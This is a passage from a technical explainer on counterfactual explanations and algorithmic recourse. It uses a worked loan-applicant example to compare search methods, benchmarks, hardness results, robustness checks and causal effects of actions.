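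Even within a single measure, the smallest change can depend on one arbitrary number. If settling the bill added less than about 0.61 to the MAD-scaled distance, instead of 1, changing all three features would be the smallest change under that measure too. The bank can't determine this number from its records, because it depends on the size of the bill and on A's savings. Ustun and colleagues suggest that an expert could set the relative difficulty of changing each feature. They also offer a cost function that treats a move as harder the higher a person already ranks. Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income, which halves the share of people who earn more, counts as over six times as hard as going from the 50th to the 55th.

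### Several answers at once

Since no measure is clearly right, a program might do better to return several counterfactuals and let the person choose. Random restarts can produce a set of this kind, but many of its members may be nearly identical. Mothilal and colleagues address this with DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which searches for the whole set together and rewards differences within it:

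loss = average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the instance − λ₂ × diversity

They set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix that records how similar the counterfactuals are to one another. For two counterfactuals, this equals 1 − 1/(1 + distance between them)², which is 0 when they are identical and approaches 1 as the distance grows.

All of A's counterfactuals have a score of 40, so the first term is the same for each. With the MAD-scaled distances, the rest of the loss is 0.14 for the income rise and the three-feature change, 0.21 for the income rise and the debt-and-bill change, and 0.58 for the two counterfactuals that involve settling the bill. DiCE would rank the first pair best. The last pair has the highest loss because its two counterfactuals require much the same changes from A.

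Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, credit and bail, asking for up to ten counterfactuals per person. Nearly all of them were valid and distinct. On the bail data, which has only one numerical feature, most of the ten from the next best method were duplicates or invalid. Diversity increased the distance from the original data, because a varied set has to include some counterfactuals that are further away. DiCE can afterwards undo small changes to numerical features as long as the altered outcome holds, which brings the counterfactuals somewhat closer. Some of its suggestions were useless as advice, such as getting married to earn more, but users can specify which features DiCE should not change.

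DiCE still requires the user to choose λ₁ and λ₂ in advance. Dandl and colleagues argue that such weights are hard to set beforehand and hide the trade-offs between objectives, so their method, MOC, doesn't use them. It keeps four objectives separate: a score in the desired range, a small Gower distance, few changed features, and closeness to a real record. MOC returns the Pareto set, which contains every candidate for which no other candidate is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one.

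| Counterfactual | Gower distance from A | Features changed | Gower distance to the nearest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 54 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Debt 8, bill settled | 0.47 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Income 40, debt 10, bill settled | 0.44 | 3 | 0.09 |

None of A's three counterfactuals is better than another in every column, so comparing them would not rule any out. The income rise is closest to A and changes the fewest features. The debt-and-bill change came last in the MAD-scaled ranking but most resembles a real applicant.

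MOC searches with a genetic algorithm. It creates a population of candidates, mixes their feature values, alters some at random, resets a few to the person's own values, and keeps the best for the next generation. The search requires only the model's predictions and the records.

MOC uses single-feature curves to create its first generation of candidates. The more a feature's curve varies, the more likely MOC is to change that feature, with probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent by default. A's curve for the bill is flat, so only about one candidate in a hundred would start with the bill settled. Later mutations can still change the bill's status, but the search starts biased against every counterfactual that needs the bonus.

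Dandl and colleagues applied MOC to a 22-year-old woman in a German credit dataset, to whom the model gave a 0.41 probability of being a good risk. MOC found 136 counterfactuals, of which 82 reached the target of 0.5. All 82 changed the length of the loan and 86 per cent changed the amount, always downwards. An analyst can conclude that the length of the loan matters most in this case, but 82 options are too many to put in a letter to an applicant.

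### Answers with a proof

When any of these searches finds nothing, the person may have no way to get the loan, or the program may have missed one. Ustun and colleagues remove this doubt for linear models, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features. They list the values each feature could take, assign a penalty to each value, and use an integer-programming solver to pick one value per feature so that the score reaches the cut-off with the lowest total penalty. The solver either finds that combination or proves that no combination of the listed values reaches the cut-off. In their experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second.

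The user can add rules, for example that education can only increase or that the number of credit cards must be a whole number. After finding a solution, the program can exclude that combination of features and solve the problem again, building a list of the smallest change for each combination. For one person refused credit, one change on the list was to raise the latest payment from $0 to $790.

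The bonus makes the bank's score nonlinear, but a solver could handle it using a yes-or-no variable for the bonus and constraints that tie this variable to the debt and the bill. If A's income is fixed and the debt cannot fall below 10, the best possible score is 38, and the solver would prove that A cannot get the loan. Ustun and colleagues used such proofs to audit models trained on data from 30,000 credit-card customers. Some of the models left some customers with no way to change the decision, although other models performed nearly as well without this problem. The researchers traced the problem to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted.

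*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to nonlinear models. Its method, MACE, translates both the model and the distance into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance. MACE uses binary search to narrow down the shortest distance at which one exists, starting at half the largest possible distance. It tries a shorter distance when the solver finds a counterfactual and a longer one when it doesn't.

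With the Gower distance, the checks for A would go as follows:

| Distance | Is there a counterfactual within it? |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes |
| 0.25 | yes |
| 0.125 | no |
| 0.1875 | yes |
| 0.15625 | yes |

After five checks, the solver has proved that an income rise of 15,000 euros is too small and has found that a rise of 18,750 is enough. Further checks would narrow this range around the true minimum of 16,000 to any desired precision.

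Karimi and colleagues call MACE model-agnostic because it handles trees, forests and neural networks. It still requires access to the complete model, because it translates the model into formulas. Brughmans and colleagues left MACE out of their comparison, partly because its software restricts how the data can encode categories. They also note that relying on a solver makes it slow.

### Starting from people who got the loan

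Speed matters when a system makes many decisions. Belgian customs handle about 9.5 declarations a second, and Brughmans and colleagues want officers to have an explanation for every suspicious declaration. They also require full coverage, meaning the method must find a counterfactual for every instance.

An adaptation of Martens and Provost's word-deletion method to tabular data replaces feature values with the average or the most common value in the data. For A, the replacements are an income of 46.5, a debt of 11.8 and no unpaid bill. Even with all three, A's score is only 34.7, so the method would find no counterfactual for A and its coverage would be incomplete.

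NICE, a method by Brughmans and colleagues that is described in *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2025), starts from the nearest real record for which the model correctly predicted the other class. It copies that record's values into the instance one feature at a time, each time keeping the version that scores best on a chosen goal, such as changing few features. It stops as soon as the outcome changes. In the worst case it copies the whole record, which is certain to have the desired outcome.

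NICE uses the Gower distance without the averaging. Suppose the bank was right about all ten applicants. The nearest one to A with a loan is Applicant 10, who earns 70, owes 20 and, like A, has an unpaid bill. Copying the income raises A's score to 56, so NICE stops and recommends an income of 70. That is double the rise A needs, because NICE can only use values from the neighbour. With the MAD-scaled distance, the neighbour would be Applicant 5. If each step takes the copy that raises the score most, NICE copies Applicant 5's debt of 6 and then the clean file, and A's score reaches 42.

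NICE needs only the model's predictions and a set of records. Brughmans and colleagues compared it with six other methods on 40 datasets and report that it did best overall at finding counterfactuals that change few features, stay close to the original case and are plausible, meaning that they resemble real cases. The versions of NICE that aimed for plausibility gave up some closeness or changed more features.

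Generative models learn what real cases look like and use this to propose new ones. CCHVAE uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress a case into a short code and rebuild a case from a code. It tries codes further and further from the instance's own until a rebuilt case gets the desired outcome. PPCEF adds a term to the loss to favour counterfactuals in regions where data are common. It estimates how common they are with a normalising flow, a neural network that calculates probability densities. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) trains an autoencoder to rebuild each case as a counterfactual. Its loss has seven parts, including penalties for breaking rules such as "more education means greater age". Most of the computation happens during training, so generating each new counterfactual takes little.

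| Method | What it adds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | A single close counterfactual | The model's gradients |
| DiCE | A varied set | Gradients, though later software can work without them |
| MOC | A set showing the trade-offs | Predictions and records |
| Integer programming | The cheapest action, or proof that none exists | The weights of a linear model |
| MACE | A proved limit on how much closer any counterfactual could be | The whole model, as formulas |
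| NICE | A quick answer for everyone | Predictions, and records with true outcomes |
| CCHVAE | Counterfactuals that resemble the data | Predictions, and records for training |
| PPCEF | Counterfactuals in regions where data are common | Gradients, and records for training |

### How hard the problem is

For mathematical reasons, none of these methods quickly finds the nearest counterfactual for every kind of model. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results and adds new ones. For linear models, single decision trees and monotonic models, the nearest counterfactual can be found in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In a monotonic model, such as the bank's formula, raising a given feature always moves the score in the same direction or leaves it unchanged.

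Finding the smallest change that alters the outcome is NP-hard for ordinary neural networks and for ensembles, even ensembles of linear models. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Requiring the counterfactual to be plausible can make the problem hard even for a single linear model.

Artelt and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee an answer close to the best one for neural networks with one hidden layer, ensembles of trees, or nearest-neighbour classifiers. Such a method cannot even guarantee that the loss will be at most a billion times the smallest possible. The factor can be this large because the loss includes the gap between the score and its target, and it can be hard to tell whether any input reaches the target.

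A bank is in a better position than the theorem assumes, because it has records of people it approved and so knows some inputs that work. Finding the nearest such input is still hard. Artelt and colleagues credit Weng and colleagues with an earlier result about distance alone. For a neural network with n neurons, no fast method can guarantee a counterfactual within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest distance. For a thousand neurons, that factor is about 7.

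These results concern the worst case, and the newer ones assume that all features are yes-or-no. Much less is known about continuous features such as income. Practical problems can be far easier. Integer programming is NP-hard in general, but the solver used by Ustun and colleagues needed only a fraction of a second. Artelt and colleagues recommend settling for a reasonably good counterfactual in most applications, and choosing a simpler model where finding the best counterfactual is essential. A bank with a neural network therefore usually can't promise A that a proposed change is the smallest possible, only that it is the smallest its program found.

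### The CEL benchmark

With so few guarantees, the quality of most methods has to be measured by experiment. Earlier comparisons used different data, models and measures, so their rankings are hard to combine. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026) benchmarks 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions. Ten of the methods explain single instances, and the other four look for changes that suit a whole group or population. Thirteen of the datasets are for classification and five are for predicting a number. They range from 178 to about 94,000 records.

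The benchmark divides each dataset into five parts and uses each part in turn for testing. It trains the model to be explained, either a logistic regression or a small neural network, on the remaining data, and then trains a normalising flow on the same data to estimate how common a case is. Each method must produce counterfactuals for the test cases that lack the desired outcome. The benchmark measures the share of counterfactuals that are valid, their distance from the original cases, the fraction of features changed, the density of the data around them, and the computing time.

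Furman and colleagues conclude that no method is best at everything. Their account of which method leads on what differs between the results section and the conclusions:

| Property | Results section | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | CADEX, then PPCEF and CCHVAE | CADEX and Wachter's search |
| Few features changed | DiCE, then CEGP and CADEX | DiCE and CEGP |
| Plausibility | PPCEF and CCHVAE | SACE the strongest, PPCEF and CCHVAE strong |
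| Time | CCHVAE (11.7 seconds on average), then CADEX | Wachter's search (under 1 second) |

CADEX is based on a technique for fooling neural networks with small changes to the input, CEGP steers its search towards a typical member of the desired class, and SACE adapts real cases. CEGP was the slowest, averaging 474 seconds.

The main chart for classification covers seven methods but not Wachter's search, so the conclusions probably draw on the fuller results in the supplement, which would explain part of the disagreement. In the main text, Wachter's search appears only in the tests on predicting a number, where it took 7.4 seconds and did better than the only other method tested. SACE, however, is in the main chart, and the results section mentions only that its counterfactuals are far from the instance. The conclusions may rely on a different measure of plausibility, since the benchmark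 also includes one that detects outliers. Both sections agree that DiCE changes the fewest features and that CADEX stays close to the instance, so those findings are more reliable than the rankings for plausibility and speed.

PPCEF's good plausibility result also calls for some caution. PPCEF searches for regions to which a normalising flow assigns high density, and the benchmark measures plausibility with a normalising flow too. Furman and Zięba helped develop both PPCEF and the benchmark.

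The benchmark doesn't include MOC, integer programming, MACE or NICE. Both of its classification models supply gradients, which suits Wachter's search and PPCEF, so its results don't show how the methods compare on tree ensembles. A bank that uses a tree ensemble would have to run its own test.

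## Checking that the counterfactual is realistic and stable

A search for counterfactuals can find a small change that exploits a mistake in the model rather than one that explains how the model works. Attackers solve nearly the same minimisation problem as Wachter and colleagues to find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. One such input is a 3-D printed turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle.

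### Explanations and adversarial examples

Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are formally equivalent but argue that they differ in whether people can make sense of the features that change. People can understand a change in an applicant's income, for example, but not a change in the brightness of scattered pixels.

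Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ because an adversarial example must be misclassified, meaning that the model's answer differs from the true label, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or not. An image classifier that never makes a mistake therefore has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals. For example, if a picture of a 3 is changed until this classifier reads it as a 9, the result is a picture of a 9. In Freiesleben's loan example, the bank's form asks about pets, and an applicant gets the loan by claiming two more than they have, which makes them no more likely to repay.

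Freiesleben's second, lesser distinction is that an attack still works if it changes the input slightly more than necessary, whereas a counterfactual that does so can mislead. For example, if a counterfactual changes an applicant's gender even though the model ignores gender, the applicant will think gender mattered.

The same search tends to produce adversarial examples for images and usable explanations for tables. Freiesleben attributes this to differences in the data. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the classes lie far apart in it, so the nearest input with a different label is likely to be unlike any of the training data. Tables have fewer features, with simpler dependencies between them.

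Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the calculations themselves. If the score is linear with weights w, and distance means squared change, then a search like Wachter's that exactly reaches its target makes this change:

change = (target − score) / |w|² × w

Here |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. DeepFool, a well-known attack, takes the same step. While A's bill is unpaid, the weights are 1 for income and −1 for debt, and A is 16 points short, so both methods would raise A's income by 8 and cut the debt by 8.

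Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared attacks and counterfactual methods on two real datasets, on income and bail, by checking whether they ranked the features similarly by size of change. The average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 when both methods followed gradients or both used a generative model, and as low as 0.63 when one followed gradients and the other used a generative model. They ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models. These experiments can't resolve the question because they measured how similar the changes were, not whether the model was wrong about the altered cases.

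Freiesleben's criterion is hard to apply to loans because nobody knows whether a hypothetical applicant with A's income and a debt of 8 would repay. In practice, people check whether the counterfactual has any connection to real cases, which is easier.

### Counterfactuals with no real case behind them

Suppose the bank replaced its formula with a random forest that approved people with an income of 38, an unpaid bill and a debt between 12.5 and 13, but refused all similar applicants outside that range. A counterfactual search would then return advice for A to pay off 1,000 euros. No applicant in the records has had that combination of values, so the advice would be based on a chance result of training.

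In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case without the model's decision changing along the way, and unjustified otherwise. Their test samples random points in a ball around the instance being explained, which extends to the nearest correctly classified training case of the other class. It keeps the points that the model assigns to that other class and links those that lie close together. If a cluster isn't linked to a training case, the test samples further out until the cluster either joins one or stops growing.

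Across five combinations of dataset and model, between 29 and 81 per cent of instances had at least one unjustified region nearby. The average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified was much smaller, and was highest, at 27 per cent, on data about reoffending. Laugel and colleagues then ran three search methods on the instances most at risk. The methods usually found justified counterfactuals, with 94 to 98 per cent justified on the reoffending data but only 63 to 70 per cent on the small iris dataset of flower measurements.

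Passing the test is also a fairly weak guarantee. Every counterfactual for a logistic regression is justified, even one with a combination of values that no real person has, because all points on the same side of the model's boundary are connected. A's three counterfactuals all pass for much the same reason.

### Measuring how realistic a counterfactual is

The simplest measure of plausibility is the average distance from the counterfactual to the few records nearest to it. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) lists both this measure and a trust score, which uses the nearest training cases of each class separately. The table below applies both ideas to A's counterfactuals, using the MAD-scaled distance and leaving A out of the records.

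| Counterfactual | Distance from A | Average distance to the three nearest applicants | Nearest approved applicant | Nearest refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 54 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 1.57 |
| Income 40, debt 10, bill settled | 2.39 | 1.43 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| Debt 8, bill settled | 2.71 | 1.32 | 0.82 | 1.64 |

The closer a counterfactual is to A, the less it resembles the other applicants. An income of 54 with A's current debt and bill is closer to an applicant the bank refused than to any it approved. This conflict is common because the nearest counterfactual lies right at the cut-off, where *CountARFactuals* (2024) points out there may be few real cases. If most people are either clearly creditworthy or clearly not, a realistic counterfactual has to lie well past the cut-off.

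Each measure has its own blind spot:

| Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest records | A point next to one odd record looks realistic, even if hardly anyone else is nearby |
| Local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are | The score is relative, so a point among scattered outliers can look normal |
| Density estimate | The estimate itself may be poor, especially with many features or with categories |
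| Lying within the outer limits of the data (the convex hull) | The limits can enclose empty regions |
| Agreement of other classifiers, trained independently | They may share the original model's mistake |

*CountARFactuals* points out the problem with using nearest records, and *PAR* (2026) points out problems with convex hulls and kernel density estimates. Kernel density estimation is an older method that adds up a small bump around each record. A normalising flow, which the CEL benchmark uses, works better with many features but requires training a second model, which can also be wrong.

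None of these measures shows that people would find a counterfactual believable. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) criticises the field for assuming, without direct evidence, that closeness makes a counterfactual plausible, and asks how close it would have to be.

### When the bank updates its model

A realistic counterfactual can still go out of date. Suppose A settles the bill and cuts the debt to 8, but by then the bank has raised its cut-off from 40 to 43, so A's score of 40 is no longer enough. Cutting the debt to 5 would have raised the score to 43 and secured the loan under either cut-off.

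*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that plan for such changes. Some methods assume that the model's weights will stay within set limits and look for a counterfactual that remains valid in the worst case. For example, if the weight on income could fall from 1 to 0.95, A would need an income of about 56.8 instead of 54. Other methods aim for a higher score, but even a high score can drop sharply when the model is retrained. With an income of 45, a debt of 10 and no unpaid bill, A would score 45. If retraining lowered the debt limit for the bonus from 10 to 9, that score would drop to 35, while an income of 38 with a debt of 5 would still score 43. A method called RobX therefore tests many points around a candidate and requires their scores to be both high and similar.

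Researchers have usually tested each method against the kind of change it was designed for. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, put eight methods through the same changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. These included new random starting weights, resampled data, a different architecture and small random shifts in the weights. Each method produced one counterfactual per person from the original network, and the researchers checked how many of the valid ones stayed valid. These are some of the results for a home-equity credit dataset:

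| Method | How it seeks stability | Still valid | Average change per feature, in MADs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | It doesn't | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest real case | It doesn't, but copies a real person | 83% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | Tests random small shifts in the weights | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | Tests a set of retrained models | 98% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | Proves validity for all small shifts in the weights | 99% | 0.95 |
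| RobX, standard threshold | Requires steady scores nearby | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict threshold | The same, more strictly | 100% | 1.37 |

Almost half of the counterfactuals from Wachter's search failed, as one might expect of points placed right at the cut-off. APΔS produced counterfactuals that were both more stable and closer to the original inputs than Wachter's search did, so greater stability doesn't always require a larger change. However, raising stability from 95 to 98 per cent required changes two and a half times as large. The strict version of RobX required even larger changes without improving stability further.

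APΔS was much less reliable on breast cancer data. After small shifts in the weights, 94 per cent of its counterfactuals stayed valid, but only 11 per cent did after retraining from new starting weights. Small shifts changed about 1 per cent of the networks' predictions on average, while new starting weights or resampled data changed nearly 5 per cent. A guarantee about small shifts therefore gives little assurance about a full retraining. RNCE's counterfactuals did stay valid after retraining in these tests, but its proof doesn't cover retraining.

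Kostrzewa and Zięba kept the cut-off fixed and drew any added data from the same dataset. A bank that tightens its lending in a recession shifts every decision towards refusal, so a counterfactual that stayed valid for all 200 altered networks could still fail.

### When other models fit the data equally well

Even if nothing changes, a bank can have more than one model to choose from. For example, a rule that ignores the unpaid bill and approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least 25 makes the same decisions as the bank's formula for all ten applicants. Under this rule, A's counterfactual with an income of 54 scores 26 and is approved. The one with a debt of 8 and the bill settled scores only 22, and the three-feature change scores 20, so whether those two work depends on which model the bank chose. A debt of 5 with the bill settled scores 28 and is approved under both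 models.

Jiang and colleagues report a 2020 analysis by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, who found that counterfactuals close to real data are more likely to hold for other models than those nearest to the instance. In their experiments, the realistic counterfactuals also required larger changes and still failed fairly often. A's case shows the opposite, since the rule accepts the least realistic of the three. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for counterfactuals that hold across the Rashomon set, meaning all models nearly as accurate as the best one. Its counterfactuals lie further from the instance, which tends to make them more plausible.

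According to Jiang and colleagues, finding a counterfactual that is valid for every model in a set is NP-complete for piecewise linear models, which include common neural networks.

### When the person misses the target

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual that asks for a salary increase of £5,342.04. Few people can arrange that exactly. One measure of how much this matters is the probability that the counterfactual still works after a random error δ:

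robustness = the probability that f(x′ + δ) is close enough to the desired output

*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses a version of this formula. Suppose A settles the bill and aims for a debt of 8, but ends up anywhere from 7 to 9 with equal probability. A has a 50 per cent chance of getting the loan. Aiming for 7.2 raises the chance to 90 per cent, and aiming for 7 makes the loan certain. Some methods let users choose the risk they will accept, since a safer target usually takes more effort to reach.

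A stricter measure is the smallest error, in any direction, that could make the counterfactual fail. For a debt of 5 with the bill settled, the counterfactual fails if debt rises or income falls by more than 3,000 euros while the other stays the same. At a debt of 8 there is no margin. The two measures can give different results, because a counterfactual may hold under nearly all random errors but fail under a tiny one in a particular direction.

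A counterfactual that remains valid when someone follows it imprecisely may become invalid when the model is replaced. Jiang and colleagues cite a proof that these two kinds of robustness are generally independent, even for linear models.

### When the input is slightly different or incomplete

People in similar situations can also receive very different advice. For example, suppose two applicants each have an income of 38 and an unpaid bill, but one owes 11 and the other 12. With the MAD-scaled distance, the nearest counterfactual for the first is to settle the bill, pay off 1,000 euros and earn 2,000 more. The second is told to earn 14,000 more. Both answers are valid, but the applicants might reasonably think the bank is treating them unfairly. *CONFEX* (2025) measures this as sensitivity, by altering the instance slightly and recording how far the counterfactual moves. One remedy is to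 return several varied counterfactuals, so both applicants see both options.

The problem is worse when part of the input is missing. Suppose A's debt is missing from the file and the bank fills in the median, 12. A search then returns a counterfactual with 14,000 euros more income, because 52 − 12 = 40. This counterfactual is valid for the filled-in data, but A actually owes 14 and would score 38.

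Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, measured how often counterfactuals fail when some input values are missing. They trained neural networks on four datasets, about wine, diabetes, concrete and a power plant, and took 100 test cases from each. They deleted one, two or three values per case at random, filled the gaps in three ways, and used ten methods to generate counterfactuals for the filled-in cases. They then applied each recommended change to the original case and checked whether it produced the desired outcome.

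| Values missing | Methods designed for robustness (median success) | Other methods (median success) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 71% |
| 3 | 70% | 59% |

Nine of the ten methods always produced a counterfactual that was valid for the case with its missing values filled in, so the usual validity check would have missed these failures. Estimating a missing value from similar cases worked better than using the average. When two of the four feature values in the power-plant data were missing and replaced with averages, most methods succeeded only about a quarter to a third of the time.

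One of the ten methods, ARMIN, looks for a change that works for several possible values of the missing feature. When the methods filled gaps the same way, ARMIN succeeded in 75 per cent of the power-plant cases and no other method exceeded 63 per cent, but its counterfactuals were the least realistic. Real gaps may do more damage than these random ones, for example if applicants with large debts are more likely to leave the debt field empty.

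Wording the advice as a target amount instead of a change can also help. If the bank assumes a debt of 12,000 euros and tells A to settle the bill and pay off 4,000 euros, A will end up owing 10,000 euros and be refused. If the bank tells A to bring the debt down to 8,000 euros, the advice works even though its assumption was wrong.

### Ranges instead of single values

An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, and any combination of values within those ranges produces the desired outcome. With the bill settled and an income of 38, the bank approves A at any debt from 0 to 8. This range is more useful than "debt 8" because it shows that 8 is the limit and that A would also be approved with less debt. If the cut-off rises to 43, the range shrinks to 0 to 5.

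In *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) compute regions in which every point is a valid counterfactual, for decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks. The user first chooses how far the counterfactual may shift. One solver finds the candidate closest to the original input, and a second finds the allowed shift that makes that candidate fail most badly. The first solver then finds a candidate that also withstands that shift. The two alternate until the second finds no shift that makes the candidate fail.

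With the bill settled, the income fixed and room for 2,000 euros of debt either way, the steps for A are:

1. The first solver proposes a debt of 8.
2. The second finds that a debt of 10 gives a score of only 38.
3. The first now needs a candidate that works even with 2,000 euros more debt, and proposes 6.
4. The second finds that the worst case, a debt of 8, gives 40, so the search returns the range from 4 to 8.

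Every combination of values within the ranges has to work, and this rules out some good options. "Income of at least 38 and debt of at most 8" meets this requirement, but it leaves out an income of 40 with a debt of 10. A range can also extend beyond the data. None of the bank's applicants owes less than 5, so if the bank used a learned model, the model's approval of lower debts would be extrapolation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), which tests intervals with users, notes that almost all existing methods still return a single point.

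### A checklist

The tests below compare two versions of the same advice. Both involve settling the bill, but the first reduces the debt to 8 and the second reduces it to 5. The second version is further from A, with a MAD-scaled distance of 3.57 compared with 2.71 for the first.

| Test | Failure it reveals | Debt 8 | Debt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the exact values the person will be given | The counterfactual is invalid, perhaps because of rounding | passes | passes |
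| Look for a path to a correctly classified real case without a change of decision | The counterfactual lies in an isolated pocket | passes | passes |
| Compare the nearest approved and refused cases | The counterfactual looks more like people the model refuses | passes | passes |
| Raise the cut-off to 43; for a learned model, also retrain it | The advice expires when the model changes | fails | passes |
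| Try another model that fits the data equally well | The advice depends on an arbitrary choice of model | fails | passes |
| Add 1,000 euros to the final debt | The advice leaves no room for error | fails | passes |
| Work out the repayment from a guessed debt of 12, then apply it to the true debt of 14 | The advice depends on a guess about missing data | fails | passes |
| Explain slightly altered copies of the instance | Similar people get very different advice | depends on the search | depends on the search |

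## Whether acting on the explanation will work

All of these tests start from the recommended values, so they can't show whether A's actions would lead to those values. Anyone can check the statement "The model would have approved this application with an income of 54" by running the model. But "If you raise your income to 54, the bank will approve you" is also a claim about A's life, because it requires A's debt to stay at 14 while the income rises.

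*What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives a medical example. A model predicts that a patient will have a stroke, but would have predicted no stroke if her body mass index had been 27 instead of 33. This counterfactual explains the prediction, but whether losing weight would protect her depends on what causes strokes.

Counterfactual explanation also differs from research on causes, called causal inference, in what it studies, as Shmueli and colleagues show:

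| | Causal inference | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usual subject | The average over a group | A single instance |
| Kind of relationship | Causes in the world | Correlations the model has learned |

In recruitment, for example, a researcher might use causal inference to find out whether race affects the chance of getting a job interview. An applicant might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the model would have recommended an interview if the CV had mentioned Python.

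A correlation can be useful for prediction but useless or dangerous as a guide to action. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes how a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Their death rate was lower because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment.

### Actions and their consequences

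A structural causal model has one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its causes, with a background term for causes that nobody measured. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) gives the example of enthusiasm for coding, which affects a programmer's activity on GitHub. An action, or intervention, replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value. The other equations stay the same and determine the action's effects.

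Suppose that people who earn more also borrow more, so that every extra 1,000 euros of income brings 250 euros of extra debt:

debt = 0.25 × income + background

The effect of raising A's income to 54 then takes three steps to calculate:

1. Work out A's background term from the present values: 14 − 0.25 × 38 = 4.5.
2. Set income to 54.
3. Recalculate the debt: 0.25 × 54 + 4.5 = 18.

A's score would be 54 − 18 = 36, and the bank would refuse the loan again. Each extra thousand of income adds only 0.75 points, so A's income would have to rise by 16/0.75, or about 21.3 thousand in total, to about 59.3 thousand, with a debt of about 19.3 thousand.

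In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) use a similar example with income and spending. If spending rises by a fraction α of each extra euro earned, income must rise by the original gap divided by 1 − α. If α is 1 or more, no rise is large enough.

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, separate the question of which profile would have got the loan from the question of which actions lead to that profile. A search for the nearest counterfactual answers only the first. Recourse by intervention answers the second by solving a different problem:

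minimise the cost of an action, such that the model approves the person after the action and all its consequences

The solution also provides a counterfactual, which is the profile the person ends up with. The survey found that most of the research had addressed only the first question.

The effect of one change on other features can also make recourse easier. Suppose A can't pay the bill because of loan repayments, but would pay it as soon as the debt fell to 10. Cutting the debt to 8 would then be enough, although the counterfactual lists two changes. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites theoretical results showing that treating features as independent makes recommendations worse in terms of effort, validity and the number of features people have to change.

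Such consequences are another reason to state advice as a target amount rather than a change. If A follows the third counterfactual by earning 2,000 euros more, paying off 4,000 and settling the bill, the extra income adds 500 euros of debt. A then owes 10,500 euros, misses the bonus and scores 29.5.

### When a curve shows a causal effect

An average curve sometimes does show what would happen in the world. Zhao and Hastie point out that its formula is the same as the back-door adjustment, a formula by Judea Pearl for estimating the effect of an intervention from ordinary data. The average curve therefore estimates a feature's average effect on the real outcome if:

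- the model predicts that outcome well;
- none of the other features is an effect of the feature on the plot;
- the other features account for every common cause of that feature and the outcome.

Checking the last two conditions requires knowing what causes what, which the model can't show. An income curve fails the second condition if income affects debt. A debt curve fails the third if, for example, losing a job both increases people's debts and makes them less likely to repay, and the model has no feature for job loss.

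Zhao and Hastie tried this on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. The average curves stayed nearly flat as air pollution rose, then dropped when it reached a fairly high level. To read the drop as an effect of pollution, they had to assume that pollution did not influence any other feature, such as the crime rate, and that the data included every common cause of pollution and prices. They left open whether the drop was causal.

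A causal claim about the model's score requires less. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, in *Causal Dependence Plots*, prove that single-feature curves and their averages show the direct effect of a feature on the prediction, with the other features held fixed. Their own plots can also show the total effect. For each value on the grid, a causal model works out how the other features respond, and the prediction model scores the result. For A, the two curves compare as follows:

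| Income | Score with debt fixed at 14 | Debt if it responds | Score if debt responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 24 | 14 | 24 |
| 46 | 32 | 16 | 30 |
| 54 | 40 | 18 | 36 |
| 62 | 48 | 20 | 42 |

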